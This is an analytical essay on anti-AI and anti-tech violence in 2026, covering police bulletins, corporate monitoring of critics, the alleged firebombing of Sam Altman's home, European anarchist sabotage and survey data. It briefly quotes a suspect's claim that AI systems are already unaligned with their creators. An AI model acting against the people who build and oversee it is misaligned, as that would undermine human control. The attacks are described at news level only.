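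Fusion centres have made similar mistakes before, warning local police about Black Lives Matter and opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 oil pipelines. In 2010 Ed Rendell, then governor of Pennsylvania, apologised because the state's homeland security officials had paid a private firm for alarming reports on advocacy groups, including opponents of fracking. In 2012 a US Senate subcommittee examined thirteen months of fusion centres' reports and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat.

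Neither newspaper reports that the police questioned or arrested anyone because of the Philadelphia bulletin. By Wæver's standard, its authors described lawful opposition as a sign of danger, but there is no evidence that they obtained any exceptional measures. Jacobin alleges more than this. Surveillance can still discourage speech without any arrests, and Hetznecker worries that it will chill discussion of what data centres do to communities. That effect would be hard to detect, because people who stop posting when they think the police are reading leave no record of it.

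### Why officials say they watch

Sergeant Eric Gripp, a spokesman for the Philadelphia police, said that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not characterise protected speech as criminal. He said that officers at the centre routinely study public information to find threats to buildings, events and communities, and that they respect people's right to protest. He declined to discuss the bulletin or say whether the monitoring was continuing.

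This is a reasonable defence of reading public posts. Police can't find the serious threats without seeing many that aren't, and after an attack people would want to know why nobody had noticed the warnings. The argument is a weaker defence of the list of indicators, because an officer who receives the bulletin may not have read Gripp's explanation and will see criticism of electricity bills listed as a sign of increased threat.

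The attacks on Altman's and Gibson's homes a few months later partly supported the analysts. But the bulletin was about attacks on data centres, and guarding every data centre near Philadelphia would not have protected either man.

Local officials also have good reason to want protection. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that officials have faced threats as opposition to data centers has spread. Most opponents are peaceful, but that does little to reassure a councillor who receives a death threat after a zoning vote.

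However, threatening to kill someone is already a crime, and police can investigate it without labeling it anti-tech extremism. The label helps them only if the people making threats are connected or learning from each other in ways that detectives would miss by treating each case separately. This is plausible for anarchist networks that publish claims of responsibility and encourage imitators. It is much less plausible for residents of different towns who each threatened their own council in anger.

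### Arrests at data centre protests

Police had arrested at least 37 people for protesting against data centres in 2026 by early August, according to Morales (2026). Most had acted peacefully and broken only what Morales calls "petty rules". Gliha and Freeman also describe arrests of residents at public meetings.

These arrests are weaker evidence for Jacobin's argument than they may seem. Councils have long had rules about speaking at meetings, and police have long removed some of the people who broke them. An officer can do so without thinking the speaker is an extremist or having heard the term. The total is also small for a movement that has hundreds of groups and held nationwide protests in July. Without arrest figures for earlier years or a count of protesters, it is hard to tell whether police are becoming stricter.

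The arrests fit Veilleux-Lepage's theory better. A public hearing is one of the lawful channels meant to make violence unnecessary, and someone arrested there for a minor breach of the rules may well conclude that this channel is not open to them. The arrests could also make the movement look more dangerous than it is. An analyst using the Philadelphia indicators might count an arrest at a hearing as disruptive protest, and so as evidence of a rising threat, even if the person had only refused to sit down.

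### Anthropic's security team

Companies monitor their critics too. On 9 September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to watch activists who object to how fast AI is advancing. Other outlets soon repeated his report, in articles including Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) and Krištopaitytė's *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (2026). The evidence is more limited than these headlines suggest.

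Part of the evidence for this view is a job advertisement from August. Anthropic wanted an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", and its list of threats included terrorism, crime and activism. By June, the company had published a similar list in an advertisement for a more senior post, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*. In that advertisement, it described the team's purpose as protecting "our people, facilities, and operations worldwide", and said that a separate team assesses individuals and groups who may pose a risk to its staff.

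The critics have a point about the wording, because Anthropic put activism on a list of threats alongside terrorism without setting lawful protest apart. But the list doesn't show what the company's staff do about activism. A security manager may need to know about a protest only because it will block the entrance to an office. The recruitment also wasn't just a reaction to the attack on Altman's home, since Anthropic had an earlier advertisement online by November 2025 for someone to monitor social media and the dark web for threats.

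A 2025 podcast provides more direct evidence. Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, said that Samdesk, a risk-detection company, had given his team an hour's warning that the organisers of a protest had brought it forward. His team then took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. So Anthropic monitored a protest, apparently a lawful one, since the organisers had changed the time because of a problem with permits. It used the information to avoid the protesters, and Ellison described no attempt to interfere with them.

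On the same podcast, one of the company's security managers said he wanted threat management to become "proactive and predictive and preventative". Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, a term that does not appear in the remarks he quotes. Most security teams would like to stop an attack before it happens, so the important question is how much evidence they require before they act against someone.

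A case reported by The San Francisco Standard suggests that Anthropic sometimes acts on little evidence, or at least shares little. A man had told Claude, the company's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told the police that he was going to kill everyone at the company but refused to show them the messages, citing its own policy. The police did not arrest him, and he later told the newspaper he had been joking. Anthropic could hardly have ignored such a message, and making an apparent threat is different from opposing AI. But because the company withheld the messages, the police could not judge for themselves how serious he was.

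Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for the company because it could face significant liability if it failed to report someone who then committed a crime. He told the Standard that as AI companies "become more hated", they come under more pressure to report people, even though they know that some of those people shouldn't be targets. If he is right, companies will report more innocent people as public hostility grows, even if they don't want to silence anybody.

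Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. It had told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police. This may mean that the tracking identifies dangerous people, but it may also mean that the company is quicker to report people it is already watching.

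The evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests near its executives and keeps track of some people it considers threatening, but not that it tracks people just for opposing AI. Outsiders can't easily check how the company distinguishes threats from critics, though, and Amodei wrote in August that the public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust". People who already distrust the company are unlikely to accept the more innocent interpretation of its job advertisements.

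### AI as critical infrastructure

The campaign to have AI designated "critical infrastructure" may be a stronger case of securitisation. In the United States, this legal category already covers dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) writes that the designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement share more information about American citizens. His unnamed sources say the main effect would be more surveillance of individual critics.

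Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked for the designation in an August report. It argued that AI is now part of almost every other critical sector, so an AI failure could damage the whole country. Boguslaw concedes that recent outages in banking and aviation may appear to support this argument. He presents the group as an AI booster, but it has often campaigned for stricter AI regulation, so it is unlikely to have asked for the designation merely to protect the companies from criticism.

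Good intentions might not prevent the effect he fears. After protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017, Oklahoma and Louisiana sharply increased the penalties for trespassing on critical infrastructure such as pipelines. A federal designation for AI would give state legislators a reason to extend these laws to data centres, though it wouldn't change the laws by itself. Congress or the administration could reduce the danger by explicitly excluding lawful protest from any designation and by limiting what companies may share about named people.

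In an October 2026 interview, *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'* (Hedges, 2026), Boguslaw offers a more general explanation, arguing that the security agencies created or enlarged after the attacks of 11 September 2001 need new categories of threat to sustain themselves. They may well have this incentive, but it doesn't show whether a particular threat, such as a firebomber, is real, just as an executive's wish to attract investors doesn't show whether his forecast is true.

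### Where the scholars side with the critics

Researchers who study anti-tech extremism agree with much of this criticism. Lubrano writes that worries about jobs, the environment and even extinction "should not be dismissed as technophobia", and that officials should engage with campaigners without treating them as a security problem. He argues that campaigners have a right to help shape progress, and that repressing or ignoring their concerns might deepen their grievances. Presenting them as a threat, he writes, "only amplifies the narratives of the most radical factions".

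Extremists tell potential recruits that the state and the technology companies are one system that will crush anyone who objects. A resident who learns that police have listed her complaint about electricity bills as a sign of danger has some reason to believe them. Veilleux-Lepage and Abrams share the concern that treating opposition as a threat could widen the grievance. The concern has some historical support in Rucht's finding, cited by Veilleux-Lepage, that anti-nuclear movements became more radical where governments repressed them.

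But Lubrano also wants businesses, universities and government agencies to share intelligence about threats to people who work in technology, which is close to what worries Boguslaw. Lubrano would limit the sharing to people who might become violent, but the Philadelphia police say they respect lawful protest, and their analysts still put boycotts on the list. The disagreement is partly about whether security agencies can be trusted to keep to such a limit. Their record with fusion centres supports the critics, while the attacks in April are a reason not to abandon intelligence sharing altogether.

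The scholars' term may make the limit harder to keep, because they already stretch it to cover some attackers who object only to AI, and a busy analyst could easily stretch it further. A narrower phrase, such as "violence against AI targets", would describe what people had done without referring to their opinions.

### Is there a rise to explain?

If anti-tech violence has not really risen, AI evangelism can't have caused a rise, though it might still have influenced particular attackers. Executives have been telling workers since about late 2022 that AI will take their jobs, and this talk would be one possible cause among several of any increase in attacks since then.

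Lubrano thinks the increase is real and began well before the current promotion of AI. He describes a quiet rise over the past fifteen years in the number of people and networks with anti-technology extremist views. Most of their attacks were minor and attracted little attention until someone attacked Altman's home. He also wants researchers to recode such attacks in databases that list them under other causes.

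Recoding old attacks would give a better count, but it wouldn't settle the argument with the critics. Moving an attack from the environmentalist to the anti-technology category makes anti-tech violence look more common without adding to the total amount of violence. Recoding could also create a false trend, because researchers newly looking for anti-tech motives will probably find them more readily in recent attacks, which are easier to read about, than in attacks from the 1990s.

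Some attackers may have changed targets. The Vulkangruppe, for example, sabotaged Tesla in 2024, before it attacked Berlin's power supply partly over AI data centres. The second attack looks like part of something new if it is counted as violence over AI, but it can also be counted as a continuation of the group's anarchist sabotage.

The existing data can't resolve this because there is no comprehensive database of attacks. Data Center Watch counts opposition groups and delayed projects, and the figure of 37 arrests covers protesters, most of them peaceful. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that records harm AI has caused or might cause, not attacks on AI. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) classifies the news about the police documents as an AI "hazard", on the grounds that AI development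 could plausibly lead to unrest.

A useful database would apply one definition to every year and record the target separately from the attacker's stated reasons, because the two can differ widely. A count by target alone would show a large peak in Britain in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, because of the attacks on phone masts. The database would also need to include threats and failed attacks, and to compare the trend with political violence in general, since an increase that also affected judges and politicians would need a broader explanation than AI.

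## What the attackers and suspects said drove them

Some of the people who have attacked AI targets, or whom prosecutors accuse of it, have left much more evidence of their reasons than others. One suspect gave an interview three months beforehand, several anarchist cells published statements afterwards, and whoever shot at the councilman's home in Indianapolis left a three-word note. If AI evangelism drives the violence, at least some of this material should contain complaints about executives who call AI unstoppable or forecast the jobs it will replace, but almost none of it does.

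### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, who was 20, travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Altman and threw a firebomb at his house before dawn on 10 April 2026. The device set fire to an exterior gate, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there. Nobody was injured.

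The National's report on the July webinar described someone throwing a firebomb at Altman, but other accounts agree that the attacker threw it at his house. The error is small, but it bears on a point the lawyers dispute. Diamond Ward, the public defender who represents Moreno-Gama, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama meant to kill Altman, and a person can try to do that by setting fire to Altman's home.

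Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with possessing an unregistered firearm and attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries a sentence of five to 20 years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). State prosecutors brought eight more charges, including two of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and a judge refused to release him before trial, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. In July the court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Prosecutors' claims about what he did and why are still allegations.

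The suspect in the OpenAI firebomb attack may not have acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if she did help him, commentators who treat him as a lone attacker will need to revise their accounts.

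### What Moreno-Gama said in January

The journalist Andy Mills interviewed Moreno-Gama in late January, after colleagues noticed a question Moreno-Gama had asked about violence on Stop AI's chat server. Mills described the conversation for Longview Investigations in the week prosecutors brought the charges. Because the interview took place before the alleged crime, Moreno-Gama can't have been using it to excuse the crime or help his lawyers, which makes it better evidence than most of what suspects say about themselves.

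He described a youth spent largely online. He watched the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro's videos before he was a teenager, later became a Bernie Sanders supporter, and then found videos about AI. He said that "the arguments of people like Yudkowsky" had drawn him in, along with those of two other campaigners, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy. He looked for good counterarguments and thought he found very few.

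In The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), the podcast version of the interview, Mills also asked Moreno-Gama what exactly he was afraid of and offered three possibilities: that AI will disrupt the economy, that it will let one person or company become a dictator, or that it will kill everyone. "Definitely the latter," he answered. The forecasts that Veilleux-Lepage objects to are mostly about jobs, so Moreno-Gama could have mentioned them here, but he didn't. Mills chose the options, though, and resentment of executives wasn't among them.

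His writing has the same theme. On his Substack he argued that AI systems had already shown themselves to be "unaligned with the interest of the people creating them", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. Prosecutors quote him in the federal complaint on "our impending extinction". They say police found him carrying a document in which he admitted trying to kill Altman and listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors. It ended with a letter to Altman, suggesting that if Altman survived, he should take it as a sign from God to redeem himself. He seems to have held Altman personally guilty, but the published excerpts don't show whether he was thinking of Altman's warnings, his sales talk, or simply his job.

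Some commentators have given him a broader cause than he claimed. The Spectator described the attack as part of "a pulse of anti-modernity" and pointed to his username, "Butlerian Jihadist". But he told Mills that "anti-AI activist" was the wrong description because AI was too broad a concept, and that he was against general intelligence. He didn't object when Mills suggested that he was fine with chatbots and with AI for scientific discovery. When ChatGPT came out, he had thought it "the greatest thing on earth" because it could do his schoolwork.

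### His complaint about promises

One passage in the interview comes close to the evangelism claim. Moreno-Gama complained about "accelerationists", meaning people who want AI built quickly, not the extremists of the same name. He said they often talk about how AI will improve people's lives, but never face the argument that "these people didn't consent for that, they didn't vote for that". He added that nobody would offer the public a vote "because we know who would win".

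The promotion of AI did annoy him, but his objection was that nobody had asked the public, and he would presumably have objected to an unadvertised AI project for the same reason. The passage fits better with the view that people turn to violence when lawful channels seem closed. It also gives no sign that executives had persuaded him AI was inevitable. He wanted limits on the size of data centres or a moratorium on building them, and pointed out that governments had regulated technology before. When Mills told him that nobody had voted on the printing press or the light bulb, he replied that those inventions didn't come with a one in four chance of killing everybody.

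The suspect's fear is therefore strong evidence that catastrophe warnings contribute, at least in this case. It supports blaming campaigners more than Abrams does, because the people the suspect credited don't run AI companies. AI executives may still have contributed. Mills notes that the suspect's estimate of the danger was consistent with what many leading researchers have said, including some chief executives of the companies he allegedly targeted. A teenager who wondered whether Yudkowsky was a crank could have found the head of OpenAI agreeing that the risk was real.

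### What changed by April

In January Moreno-Gama did not seem ready to attack anyone. He said people should exhaust all peaceful means before even considering violence. When Mills asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, he paused and declined to comment. When asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person wouldn't make "that much of a dent".

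Yudkowsky made roughly the same argument after the attack. Moreno-Gama had apparently already concluded that violence wouldn't work and, if the allegations are true, turned to it anyway. Convincing people who fear extinction that violence won't work may therefore not be enough to keep them peaceful.

The document suggests that Moreno-Gama may have expected others to imitate him, in which case he wouldn't have needed to achieve much by himself. Lubrano quotes a passage in which Moreno-Gama says that he must lead by example, and compares this to "propaganda of the deed", an old anarchist idea that a dramatic attack will inspire others. Moreno-Gama had also been struck by Luigi Mangione, whom police arrested for the 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive. He told Mills that he disagreed with what Mangione did, but thought it interesting that "a lot of people were able to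 excuse it". He had earlier used Mangione's name online in a remark about tech executives, which he told Mills not to take too literally.

The example of popular violence may have influenced him a good deal, and it is a different kind of influence from anything a chief executive or campaigner says about AI. He had a reason to want the companies stopped because he feared extinction, and the response to Mangione gave him some reason to expect approval.

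### Psychosis and belief

His lawyers attribute the attack to mental illness, which they described in April as an acute mental health crisis and by July as acute psychosis. Ward told the bail hearing that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. The judge, Kenneth Wine, accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but thought public safety came first. In July the court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which allows a defendant to receive treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but his lawyers weren't pursuing it at that point.

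Outsiders can't judge the diagnosis. Heather Trevisan, the prosecutor at the bail hearing, complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Ward replied that she didn't have to hand over any more until 30 days before trial. Mills thought Moreno-Gama seemed "an earnest, cogent 19-year-old" in January, but Mills isn't a psychiatrist, and a person can deteriorate in two or three months.

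He joined PauseAI in 2024, and his parents described his illness as recent, so his concern about AI seems to have come before the illness, and the alleged attack after it. Psychosis probably didn't cause his fear of extinction, which plenty of healthy people share, but it may have removed whatever had kept him from acting on it. In McCauley and Moskalenko's terms, the videos would then explain how he climbed the opinion pyramid, and the illness would explain much of how he climbed the action pyramid. Trevisan says that he planned the attack for weeks, but people with psychosis can make plans, so this doesn't settle how much the illness contributed.

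If the defence is right, the case is weaker evidence for every view than it first seems. Someone in the same condition who had spent two years reading about vaccines or immigration might have attacked a different house, though the warnings would still explain why the target was Altman's.

### Three words in Indianapolis

Shortly after midnight on 6 April, someone fired the 13 shots into Ron Gibson's home and left the note under his doormat. In May, Lubrano described the shooting as "reportedly linked" to tensions over the data centre project and named no suspect. Unless investigators find the shooter and establish a motive, the note is nearly all the evidence of what drove the attack.

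The note read "No data centers" without a reason, and people object to data centres for many reasons. The best guess is that the gunman was worried about local harm, because the target, Gibson, was a local official who had just backed a local project, and someone worried about human extinction would have had more obvious targets. But this is only a guess, and someone with a different quarrel with Gibson could have left the note to mislead the police.

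If the guess is right, the case favours the view that unanswered harms lead to violence, but it doesn't fit the accountability gap well. Gibson had publicly supported the project, so the gunman didn't need a substitute target. The case resembles ordinary political intimidation, which local officials faced over schools, roads and elections long before AI.

Executives may have contributed indirectly, since the boom in data centres depends partly on what they promise investors. But people can hate a data centre being built near their homes without having heard of Altman or Amodei.

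### Anarchist attacks in Europe

Anarchist cells usually publish their reasons. In November 2025, one set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at the American company Equinix's data centre in Meudon, outside Paris. According to Lubrano, the cell justified the attack by accusing Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. It claimed that the company works with the arms and security industries that develop AI surveillance and weapons for the war in Gaza and for border control. The cell objected to what it believed AI was already doing to people.

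The Vulkangruppe sabotaged Berlin's power cables in January 2026, cutting off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The group said it was resisting the fossil fuel industry and AI's data centres to protect the Earth and its inhabitants. This slightly resembles Moreno-Gama's reasoning, but the group fears an ecological disaster, to which AI contributes mainly by using electricity. The group has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, including on railways and power lines, so AI can only have given it one more reason to continue.

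On 7 April 2026, the day after the Indianapolis shooting, anarchists attacked the construction site of a new technology centre at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, and electrical facilities near Bourges in France that supply arms factories. The cells that claimed responsibility denounced the link between technology, research and war. Lubrano's May account names no suspects for these attacks or for those in Meudon and Berlin.

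All four sets of anarchists complained about harms, mostly surveillance, war and damage to the environment, which are on Veilleux-Lepage's list of grievances. But he expects violence from people who find lawful channels closed, and insurrectionary anarchists reject the state on principle. They didn't turn to violence because petitions to the Berlin authorities about electricity demand had failed. Better appeals procedures probably wouldn't win them over, but might leave them with fewer sympathisers.

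Promotion does appear as a grievance in a related campaign against Tesla. In the spring of 2025, anarchists attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities, including Toulouse, Rome and Berlin. Lubrano writes that they saw the company as a symbol of surveillance and of "environmental harm masked as green innovation". They objected to Tesla's sales talk because they thought it was false, whereas the claim that AI evangelism contributes to extremism assumes that people believe the forecasts and become desperate. The campaign also concerned electric cars and overlapped with widespread protests against Musk's work for the US government, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to forecasts about AI.

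### The arrest in Rome

On 3 April 2026, Italian police in Rome arrested a suspected follower of Kaczynski, aged 26. He allegedly encouraged attacks on major institutions and spread material that promotes violence. Lubrano describes his motive as anarcho-primitivism, a form of anarchism that regards civilisation itself as oppressive and calls for a return to pre-industrial life. Lubrano doesn't report any trial over these allegations.

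Lubrano's description of his beliefs does not mention AI. A man who wants to abolish modern technological society has a complaint against the chief executives of railways and dairies as well as those of AI companies. The case therefore supports none of the explanations that start from AI. It shows that the doctrine can still attract followers by itself, as it did in Mexico, where Individualists Tending Towards the Wild killed a nanotechnology scientist in 2011.

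### Cases with a weaker connection to AI

The gunmen who attacked a mosque in San Diego regarded technology as one threat among several, according to *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters* (Abrams, 22 May 2026). But they attacked a mosque rather than a technological target, which points towards hatred of Muslims. Hostility to technology would be a secondary part of their cause in the scheme Abrams set out for GNET. She thinks existing extremist movements can also co-opt people's grievances about AI, which would make those grievances useful to recruiters even when they aren't the reason for an attack.

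Abrams had better reason to mention the Zizians in her essay on apocalyptic rhetoric. They are a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, who combined fear of AI with militant veganism and an elaborate theory of the mind. But little about the six deaths connected with the group has to do with AI. Two of the dead were associates of the group. The others were a California landlord who had been in a rent dispute with several of the group, the parents of one member, in Pennsylvania, and a US border agent, who died after a traffic stop in Vermont in January 2025. Prosecutors have charged one associate with murdering the landlord and another with murdering the agent.

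Fear of AI helped bring these people together, and it may have taught them that ordinary morality was inadequate for the emergency they saw. That would support Abrams's argument that apocalyptic belief weakens scruples, but it doesn't explain why a landlord died. The group formed years before ChatGPT, so the recent promotion of AI can't have created it. Its best-known protest, in 2019, was outside an event held by the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation close to the people who warn about AI.

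The alleged plot against the UFC fights at the White House in June 2026 should count towards one of these views only if the words of the accused connect it with AI, because a martial arts event attended by politicians is an attractive target for many kinds of extremist. The same caution applies to the shots fired near Altman's house two nights after the firebombing. Police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, over the shots, and OpenAI denied that the incident had any link to Altman. The Spectator commented that the denial might be true, or might be what a company says when somebody has attacked its chief executive twice in a weekend, but doubts about the denial aren't evidence of a motive.

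Crowd protests need a separate category. Breaking into a Microsoft site near Amsterdam, as protesters did in November 2026, is a different sort of act from shooting at a bedroom window or trying to burn down a house. Counting both as anti-tech violence would make the movement look far more dangerous than it is. It would also mix up the motives of protesters and attackers, since a crowd can contain people with every grievance on Veilleux-Lepage's list.

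The threats against local officials that Gliha and Freeman reported in September fall somewhere in between. They may well show that feeling had hardened since the spring, but to learn what drove them, someone would have to read each threat and see whether the writer mentions the water supply, jobs or the end of the world. In October, McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, compared the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes had emerged. The title's question is fair, because most of the people described so far had some older cause, and only Moreno-Gama had clearly acquired his from the debate about AI.

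### The motives side by side

A dash in the table means that published accounts of what the person or group said don't mention the motive, but investigators may not have ruled it out.

| Case | Extinction fear | Local harm | Surveillance or war | Older ideology | Promotion of AI | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's home, April 2026 | Main reason | – | – | – | A complaint about promises made without consent | How far illness explains the act |
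| Gibson's home, April 2026 | – | Likely | – | – | – | The gunman's identity and reasons |
| Rome arrest, April 2026 | – | – | – | Main reason | – | Whether the allegations are true |
| Berlin power cables, January 2026 | – | – | – | Main reason, with AI's use of electricity | – | Who carried it out |
| Meudon data centre, November 2025 | – | – | Main reason | Anarchism | – | Who carried it out |
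| Pisa and Bourges, April 2026 | – | – | Main reason | Anarchism | – | Who carried them out |
| San Diego mosque | – | – | – | Probably the main reason | – | How much technology mattered |
| Zizians, 2022 to 2025 | In the background | – | – | Militant veganism, among other beliefs | – | Why several of the killings happened |

The promotion column has only one entry, a complaint that fits another view better. No case directly supports the claim that executives drive people to violence by calling AI inevitable.

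None of these attackers or suspects is on record as saying that AI took his job or would take it. Lost work is central to the argument about evangelism and is the first of Veilleux-Lepage's clusters of grievances, so its absence is a problem for both. Mills came closest when he said, describing the wider backlash, that a growing number of young people see AI as the reason they can't find work and see billionaires getting rich from it. Moreno-Gama, who had a part-time job in a pizzeria and was taking college classes, told Mills that the economy wasn't his main fear.

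Eight cases are too few to conclude much from an empty column. Journalists and researchers also chose them because the target or the attacker's statements involved technology, so they are not a random sample. A man who assaults his manager after software replaces him would probably be recorded as a case of workplace violence, and nobody would ask what he had heard Amodei say. Job losses could be causing some violence of this kind without anybody calling it anti-tech extremism.

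### How far to believe a manifesto

People who write manifestos are choosing how to be remembered. Moreno-Gama allegedly put his name on the document and emailed a version to his former college on the day of the attack, so he plainly wanted people to read it. The January interview is a useful check on the manifesto, but he knew he was speaking to a reporter, Mills told him the story was about political violence, and the published version was edited.

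Most readers know the document only through the prosecutors, who have an interest in its political parts. Craig Missakian, the US attorney, said that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Ward has a similar interest in evidence of psychosis. Federal prosecutors mentioned extinction in their complaint, but the press release they issued the same day left it out and said that Moreno-Gama "advocated against AI", so anybody who read only the press release might take him for a modern Luddite.

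Anarchist statements have different weaknesses. A cell writes for its own movement and in its vocabulary, so it tends to describe any target as part of the same system of domination, whatever first led its members to choose it. Researchers can add to the confusion. The saboteurs of French high-speed railways during the 2024 Olympics justified their attack partly by calling the Games a "testing ground" for mass policing. Lubrano suggests that this concern is potentially linked to AI surveillance at the Games. It could be, but counting the attack as violence over AI would mean relying on his suggestion, not on anything the saboteurs are known to have said about AI.

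The evangelism claim is hard to test, mainly because people often don't know what influenced them. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people will confidently explain their behaviour by reasons that had no effect on it and overlook others that did. Years of hearing that AI is about to change everything could have made Yudkowsky's argument feel more urgent to Moreno-Gama without his noticing. People worry about superintelligence killing everyone only if they think somebody is about to build it, and AI executives insist most loudly that they are about to.

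This defense of the claim is plausible, but if evangelism can influence attackers without showing up in what they say, their statements can't count as evidence for or against it. Supporting the claim would require other evidence, such as a record from a suspect's phone or computer of what he watched and in what order. Moreno-Gama told Mills that he encountered ChatGPT first, then the campaigners' videos, then PauseAI. He did not include executives' speeches in that account. He rarely posted on PauseAI's server, so his messages there can't show much of what he was reading and watching.

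The influence of executives may be easier to find among the attackers' admirers than among the attackers. After the firebombing, anonymous users on Reddit and elsewhere compared Moreno-Gama to Mangione, and some wanted more attacks. They could admire him without sharing his fear of extinction. If Mills is right about why so many young people resent AI, some of them may have been thinking about their own job prospects and Altman's money.

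## What surveys show about fear of technology and support for violence

There are few attackers, and they may not know what influenced them. Surveys can cover thousands of people who have heard the same forecasts and warnings, so researchers can test whether those who fear technology most are also the most likely to approve of violence. The results are of little use for predicting who will attack, because hardly any respondents ever do.

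A 2026 study in Terrorism and Political Violence found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults, as quoted by Abrams in a November article for GNET. The view that blames promotion of AI and the view that blames warnings about it would both be hard to defend if fear of technology and approval of violence were unrelated. But the finding supports these views less than the word "robust" may suggest.

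In statistics, an association is robust if it holds when researchers change their method, for example by adding controls for age, income or party. A robust association can still be weak. Suppose that 4 per cent of people who fear technology approve of political violence, compared with 3 per cent of everyone else. A large enough survey would detect this difference reliably, although 96 per cent of the fearful people would still reject violence. Abrams doesn't say how strong the association is or what the researchers controlled for, so her readers can't tell whether the real difference is this small or much larger.

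"Technological fear" could also mean several things, such as fear of losing a job, of police using facial recognition, or of extinction. Zilinsky and Zeitzoff developed a scale of anti-technology attitudes that measures three separate areas of hostility, and tried it on two samples of Americans. AI evangelism could plausibly cause fears about work and unstoppable change, but not every fear that such a scale might measure.

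### What else could explain the association

Someone who distrusts nearly everyone in authority will probably distrust the companies that build AI, and may also think politics is so corrupt that violence is justified. In a population with many such people, fear of technology and approval of violence would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

Earlier research suggests several possible common causes of fear of technology and support for violence. *Who Supports Political Violence?* (Armaly and Enders, 2022) found that a sense of victimhood, authoritarianism and populism were among the strongest predictors of support for violence, and that anxiety and powerlessness were also related to it. An anxious person who feels powerless has obvious reasons to worry about AI too. *How Emotional Traits and Practices Lead to Support* (Anastasio, Perliger and Shortland, 2023), a survey of 1,202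 people, found that aspects of both anger and anxiety were associated with greater support for violence. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concern about AI varied with their general trust in science.

Fear of AI may also be part of a wider fear of change. *Fear of social change and political illiberalism* (Dolan, 2023) describes a December 2022 survey of 1,393 Americans in which fear of social change partly explained the link between populist attitudes and support for violence. The data were observational, so this result has the same weakness as the 2026 finding.

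Fear of AI overlaps with other fears. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2 per cent of respondents were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work, and 69.1 per cent were afraid or very afraid of corrupt government officials. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of respondents must have feared both, and the true share is probably much higher. If these people were more likely to approve of violence, a researcher who had asked only about AI might attribute an effect of fearing corruption to fear of AI.

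Researchers can control for distrust, but only as well as they can measure it. One or two questions about trust in government won't capture everything that makes a person suspicious, and whatever they miss can still produce an association between fear of technology and support for violence. Support for violence could also lead to fear of technology. For example, a young man who already approves of violence might join an eco-fascist chat group because he hates immigrants, and learn to fear technology there.

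### Careless answers

Respondents who don't read survey questions properly can also make fear of technology and support for violence appear linked when they aren't. Suppose 950 of 1,000 respondents answer carefully. Of these, 400 fear technology and 550 don't, and 2 per cent of each group approve of violence. The other 50 rush through and tick "agree" every time, so they count as both fearing technology and approving of violence. The survey now has 58 supporters of violence among 450 fearful people, or 13 per cent, compared with 2 per cent among the rest. Fearful people appear more than six times as likely to support violence, entirely because of the 50 careless respondents.

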